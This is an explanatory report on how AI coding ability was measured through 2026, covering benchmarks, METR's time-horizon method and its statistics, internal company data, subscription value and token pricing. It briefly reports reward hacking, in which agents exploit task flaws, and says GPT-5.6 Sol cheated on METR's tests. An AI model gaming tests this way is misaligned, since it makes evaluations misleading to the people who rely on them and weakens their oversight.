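The tests were also fairly good at detecting bad code. Among the AI fixes that failed them, METR found only one task out of 27 where a maintainer would have accepted the code. OpenAI's audit seems to contradict this, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be concentrated. METR's sample was also small and came from three projects.

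A higher score on a sound benchmark is good evidence that one model codes better than another, but it is a poor guide to how much of the work the model can take over. SWE-bench also consists mostly of small jobs. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. Measuring how long a task a model can handle requires a different metric, the time horizon.

### The harder tests of late 2026

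Several newer benchmarks try to fix these faults. Two of them hold the code to the standards of real companies.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, which Anthropic describes as a test of difficult coding tasks where the code must also meet the standards of a well-kept production codebase. In June, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on it and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Both had done far better on SWE-bench Pro, though FrontierCode has both harder tasks and stricter standards. Most recently, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0.

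Real-SWE avoids leaks by using code that was never public. Specific Labs licensed private codebases from companies and set tasks such as correcting billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first in September with 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each of the eight set-ups tried every task eight times, so 38.8% means 31 successes in 80 attempts. One more task that suited Fable could have raised its score by several points.

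Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task to complete there, such as building a program from its source code. Its developers release new versions to keep it difficult. In June the leading models scored between 82% and 88% on version 2.1. By September Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, was using version 4.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, Fable 5.1 scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%. GPT-5.5 had scored 83.4% on the older version, so comparing scores across versions would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models got much worse over the summer. The harness also affects scores here, as GPT-6 Astra scored 56% inside Codex.

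The firm combines Terminal-Bench with other coding tests in a Coding Agent Index, on which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 62, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 60. GPT-6 Astra reached its score through gains on Terminal-Bench and on a test of answering questions about code, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark (68% against 72%).

As with the September results, the ranking of the models released in November depends on the test. SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in software engineering and ten other fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out on 2 November, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software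 engineering. The paper found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon much better than its predecessors but still overrated.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of results from many users and companies, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is far ahead of Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and barely ahead on others. He recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult jobs and sees little difference between the two for everyday use.

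### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years, so no single test can track even five years of progress. A 2024 model's score on SWE-bench Verified cannot be compared directly with a late-2026 model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. To address this, Epoch combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

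The method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. If enough students sat both papers, their results show which was harder, and the examiners can then put everyone on one scale. The index does the same with models and benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score follows a simple curve, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

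Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from all the scores it has.

A benchmark's slope affects how quickly scores rise with capability. Two of Epoch's examples, the general AI tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

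The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the ratio between two scores has no meaning. The record has risen fairly steadily since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153 in November 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro at 162 in April 2026 and Fable 5 slightly higher in June. GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 166 in September.

For the software version of the index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its software engineering scores alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports software scores of 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra. On the general index, GPT-6 Astra led 166 to 164, mostly because of its mathematics scores.

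How much a three-point lead changes a score depends on the benchmark. Where GPT-6 Astra would score 50%, the formula predicts about 65% for Fable 5.1 on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 56% on one as shallow as WeirdML. The lead is also within the range of error, since Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5's general score was about six points wide and the software index uses fewer benchmarks.

The software index can't show how fast coding ability has grown, either. Epoch's method scales it to rise at the same pace as the general index, so it can only show whether a model is better or worse at software than expected from its general score.

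By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the general index. Epoch then tested them and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met that standard on any task. Despite their similar index scores, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on these tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

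## The length of software task that AI can complete

Benchmark scores give little idea of how large a task a model can complete. METR, which ran the study of project maintainers described above, measures this as a time horizon, based on how long tasks take people. It estimates that the best models could handle tasks of about four minutes in early 2023 and about a working week by late 2026. Data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies suggest much shorter horizons, partly because they are measured differently.

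### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the method. It starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a particular function. Each task has a program that checks whether the result is correct.

METR then pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

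An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Software and language models flag suspicious runs, and several people check them before METR changes any score. These checks matter most for long tasks, because the suite has so few of them that one or two false successes can noticeably lengthen a strong model's horizon.

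METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. The formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes, and p is the chance that the agent succeeds. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the value of t at which β log₂(t) equals α. When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386.

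### A worked example with GPT-5

In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. METR fits its curve to about a thousand runs, but these two points are enough to calculate the curve.

1. On the log₂ scale, 137 minutes is 7.098 and 25 minutes is 4.644, so the two points are 2.454 doublings apart.
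2. Over that distance the left side of the formula goes from 0 to 1.386, so β is 1.386 ÷ 2.454, or 0.565.
3. At the 50% point, α equals β log₂(t), which is 0.565 × 7.098, or 4.01.
4. For an eight-hour task, log₂(480) is 8.907, so the left side is 4.01 − 0.565 × 8.907, or −1.02. That corresponds to a 26% chance of success.

The same curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task. The chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute, although the estimate is unreliable that far from the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

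Even at an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. Of the tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore helps less than it would if the agent had an even chance on every task. In that case, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time. With the tasks split into thirds and even odds on the mixed ones, the figure is about 58%.

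The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human times come from people who are new to the problem, like a freelancer or a new hire, so an experienced developer who already knew the codebase would need less time for equivalent work.

### From four minutes to twelve hours

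In March 2025 METR reported that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR suggested that agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with the individual steps, which would explain why the time a task takes a person predicted the agents' success so well.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

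The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. METR measured only some models on both suites. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
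| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) |

The intervals are wide and overlap for neighbouring models, so the table doesn't show which of two similar models is better. It is much stronger evidence of the long-run rise, because the intervals for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are far apart.

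The estimated rate of progress rose when METR changed its tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on Time Horizon 1.1. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. On Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 is only 89 days. These differences compound, so over a year a horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

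### When the tasks ran out

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. All 19 were estimated to take more than eight hours.

That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which takes a person about 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

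Cotra also doubts that the idea of a time horizon works for very long tasks. An hour-long task like debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to split between people, but a month of work on an online shop is much easier to split, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page. Most software projects that take many months may therefore be collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others.

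Cotra thinks dividing up projects this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, so that easily divided work would not count as long.

METR already excludes the most obvious cases. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

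### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, a technology news site. At that doubling rate, task length grows roughly tenfold in a year.

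The older measurements are broadly consistent with this. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, doubling every 3.2 months. Measured from Opus 4.6 instead, it doubled every four months. These calculations mix two sets of tasks, so they are only a rough check. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like those in the old suite. The new figure is lower, but it comes from a different mix of tasks.

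The update also tested models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

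METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was set lower than usefulness or the finding covers other models. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

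A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of task is that companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

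An agent can check some parts of software development by running tests, which can show, for example, whether a password-reset link expires. It has no comparable way to find out whether the company should have built the password-reset page differently, or whether the code will be easy to change next year.

### How much the numbers depend on the statistics

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. The two Berkeley statisticians replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f, which is the same for every model:

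ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

METR's assumption implies that f is a straight line. It is close to one for most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 20 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them five. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

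To check that the flexible curve was better, not just more complicated, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their versions did better than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures. But for most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The choice of curve mainly affects estimates for the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since 2025, when horizons were already above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

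They also found that α, the estimate of each model's ability, follows METR's published horizons almost exactly once both are on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general coding ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the November results, because f may not stay straight beyond a day. If week-long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, as Cotra suspects, they may be little harder for AI than day-long tasks, and a small gain in ability would then greatly lengthen the horizon. But week-long tasks could also be much harder, because an agent has to get every part of a bundle right.

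METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are another source of error, because METR often times only a few people per task and ignores those who fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for both problems. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

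The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because if every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

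### What OpenAI and Google measured at work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data on how well its models do tasks that its employees give them. The models did worse on these than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to verify. Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model also includes figures on internal use.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared both companies' data with horizons predicted from benchmarks. At 80% success, the predicted horizon for the companies' models was 33 times OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

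On these figures, AI fails more than one time in five at tasks that would take a member of staff more than about ten minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

The predicted horizons are Naam's estimates of what METR would measure, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics scores raise its score on that index, so the conversion may overstate its software horizon. The 26.7-hour estimate is also well above 16 hours, the level at which METR considered its old measurements unreliable.

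In METR's November result, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and o3's was about 4.6 times. If those ratios still hold, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of seven to nine hours. That is about a third of Naam's 26.7 hours, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high. But seven to nine hours is still around 36 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 depend on the conversion from Epoch's index, but this rough estimate gives a similar gap without that conversion.

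### Whether the two kinds of horizon are comparable

The gap is real, but METR and the two companies use different tasks and probably different standards of success. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, while employees often write vague requests that rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the codebase. METR has long warned that its horizons don't describe this kind of work. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's usual work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

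The companies and METR may also measure human time differently. If the companies count how long a task would take the employee who assigned it, they are timing someone who already knows the project, while METR times newcomers. If that employee is three times as fast as a newcomer, a task that METR counts as an hour long would count as 20 minutes for the companies, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to 11-fold.

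The 80% standard is sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, which is one of the objections Naam addresses. If 15% of tasks failed for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the GPT-5 curve above, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. The 50% horizon would fall by a smaller proportion, from 137 minutes to about 89.

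Together, these two assumptions would reduce a 33-fold gap to about twofold. Both assumed numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that the gap is an illusion, but they show that a ratio of two 80% horizons is not very informative unless the tasks are similar.

The slower growth that Naam points out is harder to explain this way. If experienced employees are always three times as fast, or the same share of requests is always impossible, the internal horizon should be shorter than METR's but grow at the same rate. Models may be improving less at real work than at checkable tasks. Employees may also have given better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

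Epoch's index suggests that Anthropic is not far ahead of OpenAI and Google, at least in public models. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index score rose from 150 to 166 and METR's horizon rose from 214 minutes to about 40 hours, so each doubling of the horizon took roughly 4.6 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the software version of the index, which corresponds to a horizon about 1.6 times as long. Anthropic's lead would have to be around 23 points to explain a 33-fold gap.

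Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than the other two. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted the most compelling evidence. Without comparable internal data, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's models do better on its employees' tasks.

METR's decision to include more open-ended tasks partly addresses Naam's criticism, and Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley as a professor, welcomed the change but thought much more work was needed. He was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks.

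### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI's test, mentioned in the last section, was more direct because it gave models jobs that its staff do regularly. In February 2026, Anson Ho, one of its researchers, had first tried to automate his own work. The AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger test that followed, which includes graphic design and research planning. Models have to find the relevant background information and use tools, as an employee would.

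In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks each. A month later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while OpenAI's newer model did not improve on GPT-6 Astra's score.

Fable 5.2 could average 82% without meeting Epoch's standard for employees on any task because models earn marks for each part of a job they get right, while an employer needs the whole job done properly. A report with good charts and sound arithmetic could earn most of the marks and still miss the main finding. Hong found that models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

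Epoch's test covers one small organisation, and most of the work is research rather than software development, so the scores can't be converted into a coding horizon. But it avoids two problems with the company data, because Epoch chose tasks its staff actually complete and compared the models with the standard those staff have to meet.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace human review with a second AI, at least where there are no tests to check the code. A coding agent can check its own work more reliably when a failing test can prove it wrong.

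## How much more coding ability the same monthly fee buys

In March 2023, $20 a month bought a model that could handle coding tasks of about four minutes. By late 2026 it bought a model that could handle tasks of about a working week, along with an agent to run it. Over the same period, OpenAI's most expensive individual plan rose from $20 to $500 a month, and Anthropic's now costs $200. In 2023, no plan offered more use of the best model than the $20 one, but today Claude Pro doesn't include the best model and ChatGPT Plus tightly limits access to it.

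### What $20 bought at six dates

The table gives the best coding model in a $20 plan at each date and that model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR. All the figures except the last come from the same set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Date | Best coding model in a $20 plan | 50% time horizon | Coding agent in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (ChatGPT Plus) | 3.5 minutes | No |
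| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Claude Pro) | 4 minutes | No |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Claude Pro) | 1 hour | No |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (ChatGPT Plus) | 3.6 hours | Yes, Codex |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Pro) | About 12 hours | Yes, Claude Code |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (ChatGPT Plus) | About 40 hours, on newer tasks | Yes, Codex |

The figures for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from METR (2026), and the Claude 3 Opus figure comes from Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia. They may be slightly off, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The figures also have a gap in mid-2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests.

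From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about 206-fold in 2.9 years, or 6.3-fold a year. Based on the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone, the yearly increase could be anywhere from 4.7-fold to 11-fold. Measuring to GPT-6 Astra instead gives 6.5-fold a year, but that comparison mixes two sets of tasks.

Adjusting for inflation barely changes the growth rate. If American prices have risen by about 3% a year since March 2023, today's $20 is worth about $18 in March 2023 money, and ability per dollar has grown 6.5-fold a year instead of 6.3-fold.

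In the first year, from March 2023 to March 2024, a subscriber paid $240 and saw almost no change in the length of task the best model could handle. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth in task length at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November estimate still works out at tenfold a year.

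The table probably understates the change for subscribers. METR runs every model in a harness with tools, so even GPT-4's 3.5 minutes was measured with the model working as an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic only added agents to their $20 plans in June 2025.

But a horizon 200 times as long doesn't make a plan 200 times as useful, since few of a programmer's daily tasks take a week. Epoch AI's index suggests more moderate progress. Its record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By the index's formula, if the best model scores 50% on a benchmark today, next year's should score about 75% if the benchmark's scores rise slowly with the index, as WeirdML's do, and 95% if they rise quickly, as ARC-AGI's do.

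### How much of the best model $20 includes

A plan with a low usage limit gives only partial access to a model. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI capped Plus subscribers at 25 GPT-4 messages every three hours. Its estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 5 to 45 messages every five hours, which is at most about the same hourly rate. But one message can now start a long agent task that would have taken dozens of messages in 2023.

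Finished tasks are a better unit. In September Artificial Analysis put the cost of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort at $7.09 per task on its coding tests. FinOps LLM's median estimate for a full week's usage on Plus was $67 at API prices, which would cover about nine tasks, or two per working day. If the $100 and $200 plans give ten and twenty times as much, which are the rough guesses from the earlier section, they cover about 95 and 190 tasks a week. Lower effort would raise all three numbers, and OpenAI's November correction to its meter would lower them. Two tasks a day may be plenty for a hobbyist, but not for a developer who gives most of their coding to agents.

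On Claude's $20 plan, Fable costs extra from the first request. How much a subscriber loses without it depends on the job. When Amazon (2026) launched its own model, Ergo, in December, it also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows three of those models with the cheapest plan that includes each.

| Amazon's test | GPT-6 Astra (ChatGPT Plus, $20) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Pro, $20) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Claude Max, $100) |
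|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 80.8% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Very long tasks | 44.9% | 60.1% | 72.6% |
| Code quality | 45.2 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| DeepSWE, a public benchmark | 71.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

In its price list, Anthropic promises Pro subscribers only "more Claude models" than the free plan, so the table assumes that Opus 5.5 is one of them. Opus 5.5 did better than Fable 5.2 on the ordinary tasks at half the price per token. On the very long tasks, Fable led Opus by 12 points and GPT-6 Astra by 28. Amazon published these scores to promote Ergo, so it had little reason to favour any of the three models, although it is a large investor in Anthropic.

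The $20 plans are not far behind the best public models in time either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said Plus subscribers would get the model within days of its launch. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was then the best public model for coding, three points ahead of Astra on Epoch's software index. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, that is a lag of about two and a half months, but the index is too imprecise to rule out no lag or a lag of five months.

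Claude Pro's lag was similar. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Opus 5 followed in July. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, relayed Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 matched Fable 5 in many domains at the price of an Opus model. That puts the lag at one or two months in those domains and longer elsewhere. The extra $80 or $180 a month therefore mostly buys more usage, unless the subscriber has very long jobs.

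### The falling price of a fixed level of ability

Subscribers also gain when an older level of ability becomes cheaper, because the same allowance then goes further. In 2023, GPT-4 cost developers $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, almost certainly a much better coder, costs about $0.10 and $0.50. The sum of the two prices fell 150-fold, or roughly fourfold a year.

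Other estimates are much higher because they match ability more closely. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, with a median of 50. The estimate predates every model in the table above. The fastest declines also covered only about a year of data, so they are weak evidence of future declines.

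Competition explains some of the fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the per-token premium for reasoning models over ordinary ones dropped from 83 times the ordinary price to 0.51 times within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sellers also cut the price of models already on the market, as AWS did in *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*.

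The price of the best model rose for most of 2026. OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, then doubled its price with GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The November models reversed part of the rise.

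Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* quotes OpenAI's notice that it had switched Codex from per-message to per-token pricing on 2 April. Subscribers now use up their allowance sooner with a model that is more expensive or produces more tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen, so a subscription now costs more to provide.

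Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much companies can charge for older levels of ability. The best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 65.4% on Amazon's private software tasks. GPT-5.5, released seven months earlier, scored 55.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, released three months earlier, scored 80.8%. By this test, Ergo is between three and seven months behind. The AWS executive Peter DeSantis similarly claimed that Ergo beats the best models of "just a few months ago", as Gillin reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026).

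The lag looks shorter on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Opus 5.5 by almost seven points on DeepSWE but trailed it by 27 on Amazon's private tasks. Kimi's developers may have trained it on problems resembling the public ones. Ergo may have had an advantage on the private tasks, since Amazon built both the model and the test, although it kept the test data out of training.

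### When the cheaper model costs more

A model's price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Stanford, ran eight reasoning models on the same tasks. They calculated each model's actual cost from the tokens it used and compared that with its list price, defined as the input price plus the output price.

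The March version of the paper covered nine tasks. Its clearest example for programmers is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Claude Opus 4.6's list price was more than eight times Gemini 3 Flash's ($30 against $3.50), but running the whole set cost $77 with Opus and $163 with Flash.

In May the researchers expanded the study to 12 tasks, including agent work. They compared every pair of the eight models on each task, for a total of 336 comparisons. The revised abstract of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* reports that the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of them. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks. In the most extreme case, the model with the lower list price cost 28 times as much as the other.

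Reasoning tokens were the main cause of the reversals in the March version. On one competition maths problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the right answer by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 used about 500 reasoning tokens and Flash nearly 12,000. When the researchers left the cost of reasoning out of their calculations, 70% of the reversals disappeared. In the May version's agent tasks, the number of turns was a second cause, because one model may take ten times as many as another to finish the same job.

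Nobody can fully predict the cost of a single request. In repeated runs of the same question on the same model, the number of reasoning tokens varied by up to 9.7 times. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs with reasoning switched on.

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out two limits of the 32% figure. Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting, which users can often lower. They also analysed cost separately from quality, so a model could look cheap because it stopped early without solving the task. The study shows that list prices are a poor guide to the bill, but a buyer comparing models on value also has to count how often each one fails.

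The cost ratio between two models depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra's list price is 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests at maximum effort, Astra cost only about 15% more per task than Sol, so it must have used far fewer tokens. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of business planning, Astra cost almost six times as much per run as Sol ($14.00 against $2.47) and produced plans of nearly the same value. Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list price and got the same score on the coding tests, but Astra cost about 40% less per task.

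### Ergo at a tenth of the cost

In Amazon's comparison, Ergo solved 65.4% of the private software tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports AWS's claim that Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast and cost a tenth as much. Amazon gives Ergo's average cost as $1.41 per task, so Opus must have cost about $14 per task.

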